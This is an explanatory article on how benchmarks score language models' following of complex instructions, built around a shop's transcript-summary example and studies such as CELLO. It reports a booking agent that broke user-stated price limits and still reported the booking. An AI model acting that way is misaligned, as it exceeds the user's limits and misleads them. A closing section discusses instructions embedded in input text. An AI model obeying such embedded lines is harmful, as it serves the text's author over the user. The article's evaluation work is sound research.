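# Testing whether language models follow complex instructions in open-ended tasks

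## Complex instructions, and why the answers are harder to score than multiple-choice items

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to reply to text a person gives it. People use such models to summarise documents, draft letters and pull facts out of tables, and they usually want the result to have a certain length and layout, with some facts included and others left out. A request like this is a complex instruction. It sets several requirements at once, and an answer is fully right only if it meets all of them. To measure how well models follow such instructions, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method for scoring the answers.

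Scoring the answers is harder than collecting the tasks. The answers are open-ended, meaning the model writes its own text instead of picking from a list, so a program cannot simply look up whether they are correct.

### The parts of an instruction

*Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) splits an instruction into two parts. Every instruction has a task description, which states the goal and the requirements. Many also have an input text, which is the document, table or earlier conversation the model has to work on. An instruction can be hard because its task description makes many demands on content, format and length, or because its input text is long, untidy or a mixture of prose and data.

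Suppose an online shop gives a model this task description: "Summarise this customer-service transcript in three numbered points, under 80 words, giving the order number and the refund decision, without the customer's name". In the transcript, which is the input text, a customer named Dana Reed complains that a kettle from order 48213 arrived broken. The agent checks the order, apologises and promises a full refund, then corrects this to 50%. The transcript also contains a stray line, "please reply in Spanish".

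A careful marker could hold the answer to six conditions:

1. It consists of three numbered points.
2. It has fewer than 80 words.
3. It gives the order number, 48213.
4. It gives the refund decision as 50%.
5. It leaves out the customer's name.
6. It is in English, because the line about Spanish belongs to the transcript and is no request from the shop.

Each condition is a criterion, and the list is a rubric. A short program can check some of the criteria, such as the word count or whether the answer contains the string 48213. The refund is harder to check because an answer might give the decision as "50%", "half the price" or "half of what she paid", and the marker has to recognise that these mean the same thing. People can do that, but they are slow and expensive, so benchmark builders often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets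 the criterion.

Models commonly make four errors on complex instructions, according to He and colleagues, and all four can happen here. A model may break a content requirement by naming Dana Reed. It may write a paragraph where the shop wanted numbered points, or write too much, such as 120 words. It may also contradict the input text by reporting the full refund that the agent withdrew.

### How a multiple-choice item is scored

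A test writer could turn the same transcript into a multiple-choice item, such as "What refund did the agent finally approve: (A) none, (B) 25%, (C) 50% or (D) 100%?" The key is C. A program marks the item by comparing the model's letter with the key, so markers cannot disagree and marking costs almost nothing. The test writer also knows in advance that blind guessing would earn 25% with four options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) attribute the format's popularity to its low cost and exact grading without a judge.

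Benchmarks use exact comparison for much more than multiple-choice items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact comparison, alone or with other scoring methods. Only 17.1% used judge models, although 46.4% included free responses longer than a few words. The reviewed articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the share using judge models has probably grown since.

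The refund item tests a single fact. A model that picks C may still leave the refund out of its summary, exceed the word limit or put everything in one paragraph. The item cannot reveal these failures because the model does not have to write a text, control its length or meet several demands at once. Asking the model to choose the best of four finished summaries would not help much, since recognising a good summary is a different task from writing one.

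*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between scoring written answers and scoring multiple-choice items. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question and *R* the model's response. Scoring a written answer means deciding whether *R* belongs to *A*. Multiple choice replaces *A* with a single member *a*, shows it to the model alongside some wrong options, and checks whether *R* = *a*. This makes scoring trivial, but it changes the model's task from generating a correct answer to telling one apart from wrong ones.

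In one test, a model answered a set of hard mathematics problems in both multiple-choice and written form. A program can reliably verify the written answers to these problems. The model's marks on the two forms agreed poorly, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 85% of the mismatches were false positives, in which the model chose the correct option but failed to produce the answer in writing.

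Multiple-choice tests also have a flaw on questions that suit the format. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option with the question hidden. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question because its makers used a language model to write more wrong ones, it scored 41%, where guessing would score 10%. The right options must therefore differ from the wrong ones in some regular way that has nothing to do with the question.

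How badly this damages a benchmark is open to dispute. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions and without special training. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the models' written reasoning was often respectable. Many inferred the likely question from the options and then answered it. When models using this strategy chose the right option on ARC, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one. Their scores may therefore partly reflect knowledge of science.

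A later audit of 12 benchmarks, *BenchMarker* (2026), by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, builds on this distinction. It flags a shortcut only when models find the answer without seeing the question and also fail to reconstruct the question. On the benchmark TruthfulQA, requiring both conditions cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so models may have been trained on them. Dropping every item with two or more writing errors moved some of ten models by up to two places in the ranking, more than dropping the same number of items at random did.

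Multiple-choice tests also let models score well by elimination, which distorts comparisons between them. A test writer composes the wrong options for one question only, so a model can often rule out the implausible ones. Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options from several questions about the same passage into one long list and had models assign an answer to each question. On one reading benchmark, the strongest of 11 models lost 3 percentage points and the weakest lost 24, so ordinary multiple choice had inflated the weak models' scores most. When the researchers deleted some of the right answers from the pool, seven of eight models with downloadable weights still answered 87 to 100% of the questions whose right answer was missing, although the prompt allowed them to reply "none".

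A good way to score questions with one short answer is to have the model write its answer without seeing any options, then have a second model compare it with a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues got an agreement of 0.97 this way, even when a very small model did the comparison. The method requires a question specific enough to have only one answer, even if the wording varies, so it suits "What refund did the agent approve?" but not "Summarise this transcript".

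### Why open answers are harder

IBM researchers Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call tasks of the second sort ill-defined, meaning that their goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective. With no fixed objective standard for success, the marker has to rely on interpretation, judgement or an unstated preference. They cite complex instruction following as a well-known example. The label fits the shop's request only in part, because "summarise" leaves a great deal to interpret but "under 80 words" leaves little, and a single answer has to satisfy both.

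Thousands of texts would meet all six criteria. They might open with the broken kettle or the refund, and might mention the withdrawn promise or leave it out. The set *A*, in the notation of Chandak and colleagues, is too large to write down, so a marker cannot check an answer against a list.

Unlike a multiple-choice letter, an open-ended answer can also be partly right. A summary that runs to 84 words but otherwise does everything the shop asked is nearly right, while one that names the customer, invents an order number and rambles for a page is useless. If the benchmark only passes or fails whole answers, both fail. He et al. objected to this practice because smaller models all got low scores, so the scores did not distinguish between them.

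Requirements can also conflict with each other. Explaining that the agent first promised a full refund makes the summary more informative but uses up some of the limited word count. Zhou and Shbita found a similar conflict when models turned written descriptions into code for diagrams. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised one model's score for logic from 67.71 to 80.58 and another's from 58.90 to 73.90, but the combined score, an equal-weight average over all the criteria, fell. They attribute the drop to losses on other criteria, perhaps completeness. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the examples did harm and missed the improvement in logic.

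Other requirements go unstated. The shop does not say that the summary should contain no invented facts or that it should cover what went wrong with the order, but it would reject a summary that failed to do either. Some needs also depend on the reader. A supervisor reviewing the agent's conduct wants to know about the withdrawn promise, while a bookkeeper wants only the final percentage. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, make the same point about medical research, where a scientist and a family doctor may type the same short query about a vaccine paper but need quite different summaries. Each could in principle spell out everything relevant, but people seldom do.

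Raters disagree because so much is left to their judgement. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), a study of model outputs that help people understand compiled software, had three people rate each of 1,233 outputs. Their ratings differed by two points or more on 253 of them, about a fifth. The raters mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly poor outputs and disagreed about the middling ones. Raters disagree less when the questions are narrower. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people marked short factual answers as correct, incorrect or refused, and their agreement reached 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

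Two readers can disagree about a rating without either being wrong. Cachola and colleagues decided against using agreement between readers as a check on quality, because readers with different needs should rate the same summary differently. A benchmark builder can resolve some of this disagreement by stating the intended reader and purpose in the task description.

### Marking the whole answer at once

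The older of two common shortcuts compares the answer with a reference answer that a person wrote and counts the words they share. BLEU, from 2002, and ROUGE, from 2004, are the best-known measures of this type. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes several versions of ROUGE, which count shared words, shared word sequences, or the words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

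The simplest version counts single words. If the answer has *a* words, the reference has *r*, and they share *m*, a common form of the score is 2*m* / (*a* + *r*). The table shows this score for the shop's task, not counting the numbering of the points.

| Text | Words | Shared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference:** 1. The customer reported that order 48213 arrived damaged. 2. The agent checked the order and apologised. 3. The agent approved a 50% refund. | 21 | | |
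| **Near-copy:** 1. The customer reported that order 48213 arrived damaged. 2. The agent checked the order and apologised. 3. The agent approved a full refund. | 21 | 20 | 0.95 |
| **Paraphrase:** 1. A kettle from order 48213 broke in transit. 2. Support said sorry after looking into it. 3. The shop will pay back half the price. | 23 | 5 | 0.23 |

The paraphrase meets all six criteria, yet the near-copy scores four times as high despite getting the refund wrong, which is probably the fact the shop cares about most. Writing more reference answers would raise the paraphrase's score if one of them happened to use its words, but it would not lower the near-copy's score, because the near-copy differs from a correct answer by only one word.

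Real data show the same pattern. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, took human-written summaries of films and had a model put a factual error into every sentence by changing a few words. On a scale of 0 to 100, the corrupted summaries still scored 81.61 on the version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence, while summaries that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the film scripts scored 12.68. The researchers' own measure of factual accuracy reversed the order, giving the corrupted summaries 40.81 and the model's 81.05. Their measure has its own errors, but the ROUGE scores are clearly misleading even without it, because a summary with a mistake in every sentence should not win by such a margin.

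*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for factual lists, gives examples of both errors. Word overlap gives credit for the year 2002 when the right year is 2000, because the surrounding words match, and does not count "championship game" and "title game" as the same thing. In *The Illusion of Progress*, human annotators marked 200 answers to factual questions, and their agreement with ROUGE was 0.142, against 0.723 with a judge model. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, which probably widens the gap. The study also found that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below the usual pass mark for ROUGE, whether or not they were correct.

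According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), measures of word overlap have matched human judgement poorly since their introduction, and different versions of ROUGE are least consistent with one another on the best summaries. These measures remain in use because they are easy to run and cost almost nothing.

The newer shortcut is to have a judge model read the whole answer and give it one overall grade, or read two answers and pick the better one. A capable judge will match "pay back half the price" to a 50% refund, so it avoids the worst failure of word counting. But it still returns a single verdict. If it gives the near-copy 8 out of 10, the shop cannot tell whether the two points were lost for the refund or for a dull style, or whether the refund affected the grade at all. The shop learns even less from a preference. If one summary has the wrong refund and the other names the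 customer, the judge will still pick one, even though the shop should use neither.

Cachola and colleagues tested overall grades by altering summaries in ways that should have a known effect. Both of their judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Prometheus-7B, raised their grade by more than 5% when a summary grew longer without gaining any information. Adding up to five sentences from unrelated documents hardly lowered the grade. ROUGE did penalize the unrelated sentences, but it scored partial summaries higher than complete ones. The researchers then had 20 specialists, among them nurses and scientists, ask questions from their own work and choose between summaries of the literature. Across 420 comparisons, the overall grades agreed with the specialists no better than chance. Both judges are far weaker than today's best models, so the size of the failure may differ with stronger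 judges, but a single grade would still be ambiguous.

### Splitting the task into criteria

The remedy is to replace one overall judgment of the answer with a separate question for each requirement, such as whether it has three numbered points, whether it has fewer than 80 words, and whether it gives the refund as 50%. Under the six criteria, the paraphrase scores six out of six and the near-copy five, and the marker can see which criterion the near-copy failed. Separate scores also reveal trade-offs, such as when a model improves on content but gets worse on length. Each question can be checked by the most reliable method, with a program counting the words and a judge model interpreting "half the price". Zhou and Shbita recommend dividing the checks this way, and Bean and colleagues advise anyone testing an ability with several components to measure each one separately.

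Some evidence suggests that narrow questions are easier to mark consistently. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) tests systems that write surveys of research. Its judge model agreed with the majority of human experts on 83% of checks for a particular piece of content, but on only 71% of judgments about which of two reports was better organised. These are different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Agreement fell to 66% on how important a given reference was, which is also a narrow question but calls for an opinion. Together, these results suggest that splitting an evaluation into narrow questions helps most when those questions are matters of fact.

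Scoring each criterion separately can also miss whether the answer works as a whole for a reader. For example, the summary "1. Order 48213. 2. Refund: 50%. 3. The conversation ended." meets all six criteria but would be of little use to anyone, since it never mentions the broken kettle.

Besides overall grades, Cachola and colleagues tried two measures that break a summary into separate pieces of information. One counts how many pieces are relevant to a particular reader, and the other counts how many of that reader's needs the summary covers. The measures agreed with the readers slightly less often than chance. This may be partly because a model had guessed the list of needs. The researchers also fault the counting itself, because it treats every need as equally important and independent of the rest, and so misses how a person judges one adequate summary to be better than another.

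A builder can partly fix this by adding a criterion about the whole text, for instance that a colleague who has not read the transcript could tell from the summary what went wrong and how the agent resolved it. The bare list fails this criterion. However, scoring it requires the kind of judgement that the other six criteria were meant to avoid.

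## Requirements from the task description and requirements from the input text

A model that reports the wrong refund has misread the transcript, while one that writes 120 words has ignored the length requirement in the task description. Either could still meet five of the shop's six criteria, so a builder who wants to know what went wrong has to record whether each requirement comes from the task description or the input text.

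CELLO, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2023 and published at the AI conference AAAI in 2024, makes this distinction explicit. The models it tested are long out of date and its scoring is crude, but researchers kept using it, and *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among its test sets. CELLO is also a good place to start because its published results show where a distinction that looks clear in theory breaks down.

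### CELLO's four criteria

CELLO scores an answer on up to four criteria. Count limit covers the number of words, sentences or items, and answer format covers the layout, such as a table. The other two criteria concern content. Task-prescribed phrases are words or topics that the user asks for in the task description, and input-dependent query means that the answer must agree with the input text.

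One of the paper's examples uses a news report about an earthquake. The task description requires all the earthquake information, including time, location and magnitude, in JSON, a standard data format that programs can read. The words "time" and "magnitude" count as task-prescribed phrases because the user names them. The date "November 14, 2008" counts towards the input-dependent query because only the news report contains it. The format criterion covers whether the answer contains curly brackets and whether a program can read it. This example has no count limit.

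### How the researchers built it

He and colleagues drew on 90,000 user logs collected over six months from their own chatbot, and added prompts that specialists had written for work such as financial reasoning. The resulting 523 samples cover nine tasks: summarising, answering questions about a text, extracting keywords, extracting information, planning, following specialists' prompts, handling structured data, writing and brainstorming. The average instruction has 676 words, compared with 62 in the test set of WizardLM, an earlier collection of complex instructions.

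The specialists' prompts were complex but resembled one another, and many requests in the logs were too simple. To add variety, the researchers had a language model write new task descriptions, including several for summarising customer-service conversations much like the shop's. To make simple requests harder, they had a model add constraints and further turns of conversation. For example, a request for five ways to solve everyday problems became a request for a table with keywords, an introduction and steps for each method. A writing task might gain a word limit, a required hashtag and a follow-up request to revise the text. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the earlier replies in these conversations, so every model tested continued from the same history.

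Three annotators labelled each sample. The researchers kept a sample only if at least two of them agreed on its count limit and on whether a program should be able to read the output. They applied the same rule to each keyword used in scoring.

### The scoring formulas

For a maximum length, let *n* be the number of words in the answer and *l* the limit. An answer within the limit scores 1. A longer one scores

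1 − (*n* − *l*) / *n*.

With an 80-word limit, a 100-word answer scores 1 − 20/100 = 0.8, and an 84-word answer scores 0.95. The formula divides the excess by the length of the answer, so the score falls slowly, and an answer twice the permitted length still scores 0.5. For a minimum length, an answer that is too short scores *n* / *l*, its length divided by the minimum.

The format score averages two numbers. The first is 1 if a program can parse the output and 0 if it cannot. The second is the share of expected formatting marks that appear in the answer. A JSON answer that has both expected curly brackets but is missing a comma would score (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

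The score for task-prescribed phrases is the share of the required keywords that appear in the answer. The input score starts the same way, with keywords whose content comes from the input text, but then subtracts for copying:

input score = (1 − copying penalty) × (keywords found / keywords expected).

The copying penalty is the answer's word overlap with the input text, measured by BLEU. He et al. added it because some models repeat a long or untidy input when they fail to understand the instruction.

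Suppose the expected keywords for the shop's transcript are "kettle", "broken", "48213", "apologised" and "50%". An answer with four of the five keywords and a copying penalty of 0.25 scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

A short program does all of this and gives partial credit. The researchers wanted to avoid using GPT-4 to grade the answers because earlier work had found its grading biased.

### What keyword matching misses

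Very different summaries can score 0.6. One leaves out the apology, which the shop would hardly notice. Another wrongly reports a full refund, and a third is correct but writes "half the price" instead of the expected keyword. Keyword matching has the same weakness as word overlap here, and it gives every keyword the same weight.

Negation causes a worse error. The sentence "The agent apologised but refused a 50% refund for the broken kettle from order 48213" contains all five keywords, so with the same copying penalty it scores 0.75, more than the correct summary with "half the price". The penalty also lowers the scores of accurate quotations and thoughtless copies alike.

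The way the input keywords were collected may also have favoured GPT-4 when the researchers later tested it on the same samples, though this is an inference and the paper does not measure the effect. According to the appendix, the researchers had GPT-4 carry out each instruction and then list the keywords in its answer that related to the input text. The three annotators checked and supplemented these lists, but they started from what GPT-4 had mentioned and how it had phrased it. The keywords for task-prescribed phrases carry less of this risk, because GPT-4 copied them from the task description.

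The scores are consistent with the suspicion but don't prove it, since GPT-4 may simply have read the inputs better. In He and colleagues, GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5-turbo on the input criterion (0.796 to 0.760) and slightly lower on task-prescribed phrases (0.792 to 0.799). He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) released the data, scoring code and models' answers in a public repository, *CELLO*, so anyone can investigate. A fair check would be to have people write new keyword lists without seeing GPT-4's answers, then rescore the existing answers.

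Recent benchmarks still name the correct content in advance, but they write it as a statement for a marker to judge. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on professional spreadsheets, a criterion about a value states the expected value, and some criteria add a tolerance or a list of equivalent expressions. For the shop, such a criterion might read "gives the refund as 50%, half the price or an equivalent". This solves the paraphrase problem, and a marker who reads the whole sentence should also notice "refused". The rubrics of 39 tasks also guard against answers that list everything, by requiring every item of a set and forbidding any item outside it.

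### Why the two groups of tasks cannot be compared

He et al. sorted their tasks into two groups. The first has complex task descriptions and contains extraction, planning, specialists' prompts, and single-turn writing and brainstorming. The second has complex inputs and contains keyword extraction, question answering, summarising, structured data, and multi-turn writing and brainstorming. They tested 34 models, and the table gives the scores of three by group and by content criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

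| Model | Complex task descriptions | Complex inputs | Task-prescribed phrases | Input-dependent query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.776 | 0.813 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 0.429 | 0.341 | 0.306 | 0.294 |

The group scores suggest that GPT-4 coped better with complex inputs than with complex task descriptions (a gap of 0.077), and that Llama2-chat-7B, a small model from Meta, did the opposite (a gap of 0.088). In the scores by criterion, these gaps shrink to 0.004 and 0.012, and GPT-3.5-turbo's gap changes direction. The scores by criterion therefore do not support the conclusion that GPT-4 was good at using the input text and Llama2-chat-7B was good at following the user's stated requirements.

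The groups do not separate the two kinds of requirement because most tasks contain both. Of the 164 samples with complex task descriptions, 106 also have an input criterion, and 100 of the 359 with complex inputs also have task-prescribed phrases. The groups also differ in many other ways. Planning task descriptions average 1,070 words, while question-answering tasks average a 25-word description followed by an 881-word text. Some tasks are single requests and others are conversations, and the mix of criteria varies across tasks.

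He et al. attribute Llama2-chat-7B's weakness partly to poor comprehension of Chinese input. The model scored 0.708 on structured data, which is largely code and markup, but 0.135 on question answering and 0.060 on summarising. Without the last two tasks, its average on complex inputs would be 0.463, higher than its 0.429 on complex task descriptions. Whether the model does better on complex inputs or on complex task descriptions therefore depends on which tasks the researchers included in the input group.

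The scores by criterion are a better guide, but they are still inconclusive because they also come from different samples, and only the input score includes a copying penalty.

### A design that isolates where a requirement sits

To measure the effect of location, a builder would write each task in two versions that differ only in where the requirement appears. Suppose the shop attaches a short style note to the transcript, and the task description includes an instruction to follow it. In one version, the task description contains the words "write under 80 words", and the note contains a sentence of the same length that adds no requirement. The other version swaps the two sentences. The transcript, task, total length, number of requirements and word-counting program stay the same.

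The prompt must include the instruction to follow the note. Without it, the model would have good reason to treat the limit as part of the material, and the experiment would instead measure how the model handles distractor instructions.

Let *b* be the number of pairs of versions in which the model keeps the limit only when the task description states it, and *c* the number in which it keeps the limit only when the note states it. Over *n* pairs, the effect of location is (*b* − *c*) / *n*. If *b* is 30 and *c* is 10 in 200 pairs, moving the limit from the task description into the note lowers the rate at which the model keeps it by 10 percentage points.

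Moving a sentence into the note also changes its position in the prompt, which itself affects how reliably models follow it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. Nearly all of these models also followed a smaller share of the constraints when a prompt had more than 15. The builder should therefore put the note before the task description in half of the pairs and after it in the other half, and keep the number of constraints constant.

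*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) shows how to separate such influences. It studies the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents. The researchers varied the size of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction. Because they varied these separately, they could estimate the effect of each one. They did not test contradictions when the instruction was at the top of the file, so they could estimate the effect of a contradiction only for the middle and bottom positions.

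The closest thing to a direct test of location comes from agents that operate websites. *SEAM* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model booking tasks with limits such as a maximum price of £250 for a tour. The agent broke the limit in 92.6 to 100% of runs when it appeared only on a screen, and in 61.0% of one set of runs and 38.5% of another when the user stated it. Stating the limit evidently helped a great deal, but this may be both because a limit in the user's own words is easier to find and because it is more clearly binding. In well over half of the runs in which the agent broke a limit that the user had stated, it mentioned the limit in its final message and reported the booking anyway, so finding the limit was not the only problem.

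### Two labels for each criterion

The order number is hard to classify under CELLO's division of content. It looks like a task-prescribed phrase because the shop asks for it in the task description, but it also looks like an input-dependent query because its value, 48213, is in the transcript. CELLO would split the request, with "order number" as a keyword of the first kind and "48213" as a keyword of the second. An answer that gave the order number as 84213 would then earn full marks for the task-prescribed phrase and lose marks only on the input-dependent query, even though it fails the shop's single request.

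It is simpler to keep one criterion and give it two labels. *Stated in* records whether the requirement appears in the task description, the input text or neither. *Evidence in* records which text a marker needs, besides the answer, to decide whether the answer meets the criterion. The table applies both labels to the shop's six criteria and to a seventh that the shop doesn't state, which is that the summary should not invent anything.

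| Criterion | Stated in | Evidence in |
|---|---|---|
| Has three numbered points | Task description | Task description |
| Has fewer than 80 words | Task description | Task description |
| Gives the order number, 48213 | Task description | Input text |
| Gives the refund as 50% | Task description | Input text |
| Leaves out the customer's name | Task description | Input text |
| Is in English | Neither | Task description |
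| Invents no facts | Neither | Input text |

Four of the seven criteria are input-derived, meaning that their correct content must come from the input text. The least obvious is "without the customer's name", which looks like a simple rule, but a marker has to find Dana Reed's name in the transcript before checking whether the answer mentions her. The shop never names a language, so the marker infers the requirement to use English from the language of the task description.

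None of the seven requirements is stated in the input text. If the shop moved its word limit into the style note, the input text would state one of them. The marker would then need the note to check the limit, so both labels would change.

A builder can report pass rates for each combination of labels and see whether a model mostly breaks stated rules or mostly gets facts wrong. The *Evidence in* label also determines what the marker has to see. A judge model without the transcript cannot tell whether 48213 is the right number unless the criterion includes it. Judges often lack the transcript. For example, *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests about people's chats and personal records, and its judge saw only the answer and the criteria.

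A builder can test the *evidence in* label by removing the input text. He, Ju and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*. They noticed that a model could write an answer without seeing the image and still pass a judge's check of the instruction. So besides judging each answer directly, they compared answers written with and without the image, and gave credit if the image had led to a better one. Their final score weights the direct judgment and the comparison equally.

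In the shop example, a model without the transcript could still write three numbered points in under 80 words, but it would be very unlikely to guess 48213. If models often passed an input-derived criterion without seeing the input, the criterion would be too easy to guess. Prohibitions are an exception. A model that has never seen the name Dana Reed will leave it out, so it would pass the criterion forbidding that name without the transcript, even though a marker needs the transcript to check it.

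### Which labels recent benchmarks keep

Many benchmarks still sort requirements only by type. *EIFBENCH* (2025) sorts them into content, situation, style and format. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests judge models, merges several earlier lists into 7 main categories and 54 smaller ones. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which tests models that read images, has 8 main categories and 52 smaller ones. These lists help a builder vary the requirements, but the builder can't tell from a category such as "content" whether a marker needs the input text. "Mention our returns policy" and "mention the refund decision" are both content requirements, but the marker needs the transcript only for the second.

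Other benchmarks record whether the user stated a requirement. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on 4,014 criteria, labels each criterion by whether the query states it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) also separates explicit from implicit requirements, but it defines implicit requirements as those a well-informed reader would expect, such as covering side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The requirements in the shop's style note would not be implicit in this sense, because a reader could not infer them from general knowledge.

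*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has the fullest version of *stated in*. These agents receive instructions from many sources at once, including the user, the developer's standing prompt, policy files in the project and descriptions of the available tools. *OctoBench* assigns each of 7,098 criteria to one of seven such sources. It also records the kind of check, for instance whether the agent complied with a rule or wrote the required code, but not where the evidence lies. To check a criterion assigned to the user's request, the marker may need only that request or may have to look through the project's files.

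*VISA* (2026), a method for generating training tasks about images, comes closer to *evidence in*. It separates constraints that depend on the image from constraints on the text alone. It also tells the model that writes the tasks to refer to an object by its role or category, without revealing what must be found in the image. The shop example needs the same precaution. If the task description included "giving the order number, 48213", the model could copy the number without reading the transcript, and the criterion would no longer be input-derived.

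None of these schemes combines the two labels in the form proposed here. The nearest equivalent is a later analysis of *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks depend on knowledge supplied with the request. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) classified all 31,592 of the benchmark's criteria by whether they concerned the facts in the answer or a local rule about how the answer should look or what it should do. A criterion counted as ambiguous if a language model and a rule-based program did not agree on its label. Rules made up 55.4% of the criteria, facts 22.6% and ambiguous cases the rest.

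The researchers then looked for the source of each rule. A model could infer only 23.3% of the rules from the user's query, but 95.5% were traceable to the supplied text. In one example, the user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events, and a long document specifies the exact warning the log must contain if a reserved event number is missing. A model that spots the missing number but leaves out the warning has answered incorrectly.

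This result shows a gap in CELLO's framework, which treats the input text mainly as a source of facts. Input texts can also contain rules that the user wants the model to follow, and models often miss them. Zhong and colleagues examined 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single criterion and found that 75.3% of the missed criteria were rules.

An earlier study, *MMMT-IF* (2024), had concluded that models mainly struggled to retrieve instructions scattered through the input, not to follow them. Yet twelve existing methods, including several that search the text for relevant passages, barely improved GPT-5.1's results on CL-bench. Having the model list the rules before answering and then check its draft against the list helped more, raising the share of tasks on which it met every criterion from 22.55% to 28.14%. The lists covered 94.4% of the rules in the rubrics, so the model could find most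 of them when asked to list them.

Qi and colleagues used a simpler method on a related benchmark, CL-bench Life. They called a criterion explicit if at least 60% of its content words appeared in the user's final request, and implicit otherwise, which made 82% of the criteria implicit. Four recent models met 81.1% of the explicit criteria and 67.4% of the implicit ones. In one task, a user mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation, then two turns later asked which moves they should have played. All four models answered in chess notation.

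The researchers acknowledge that the rule is only a stand-in for a proper label, and the shop's task shows how it can count a stated requirement as implicit. One criterion is "The answer gives the order number as 48213". Its content words are "answer", "gives", "order", "number" and "48213". Only "order" and "number" appear in the shop's request, so the overlap is 40% and the criterion counts as implicit. But the shop explicitly asked for the order number, and the request lacks only its value. Some of the gap between 81.1% and 67.4% may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding facts rather than of noticing unstated requirements. Separate labels would distinguish the two difficulties.

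*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the source of each requirement for another reason: to find requirements that a benchmark never checks. It distinguishes requirements that the task materials state, requirements that follow from what the benchmark claims to measure, and requirements that an analyst infers from how such work is normally done. It counts an unchecked requirement of either of the first two kinds as a flaw in the evaluation.

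Their main example comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The task is to write a script that uploads a given file of user records. The task description states the requirement and the file contains the evidence, as with the shop's order number. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five invented users, one uploaded only the first record, and one scrambled all the email addresses. All three passed every test, but one added check against the original file caught them all. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an answer could alter the source data and still pass.

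## Instructions that appear inside the input text

An input text can contain rules that the user wants the model to follow, as Zhong and colleagues showed, but also sentences that only look like rules, such as the stray "please reply in Spanish" in the shop's transcript. Wording alone does not show which is which, because the right response depends on what the user asked the model to do with the text.

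### Three cases

When the shop asks for a summary of a text that contains the line "please reply in Spanish", that line is a distractor instruction. It looks like an instruction, but the model should treat it as part of the text to summarize. The model may mention the line in its summary but shouldn't reply in Spanish because of it.

If the shop instead writes, "Draft a reply to the customer, in whatever language the transcript asks for", the same line becomes a rule that the user has told the model to apply. So does a style guide or a refund policy when the task description includes an instruction to follow it.

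If the shop writes only "Draft a reply to the customer", it is unclear which language the shop wants. Dana Reed may have typed the line, in which case a Spanish reply would be sensible. The line may also be left over from another conversation, or the shop may want its staff to write only in English. A competent assistant could write in either language, or ask which one to use.

A test builder has to decide which of these cases a task belongs to before scoring answers, because a Spanish reply is wrong in the first case, right in the second and defensible in the third.

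| Case | What the task description has to settle | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The model should process the whole text | The task is done and the embedded line has no effect on how |
| Rules to apply | Which text holds the rules, and which rule wins if two conflict | The answer follows every rule that applies and no rule that doesn't |
| Unclear intent | Nothing, if the test is about handling ambiguity | Any reasonable reading, or a question to the user |

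Obeying the stray line must also produce a visibly different answer from ignoring it. If the line were "use a numbered list", a marker could not tell whether the model had obeyed it, because the shop wants numbered points anyway.

A model may ignore an instruction in the input text only because it can't carry it out. For example, a model that can't write Spanish would seem to perfectly resist a distractor that asks for Spanish. *ASIDE* (2025), a study of how models separate instructions from data, controls for this in its score. Its test uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, and adds an unrelated instruction to either the main instruction or the input. A model scores well only if it follows the added instruction when it is in the main instruction and ignores it when it is in the input.

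### Inputs that are requests in their own right

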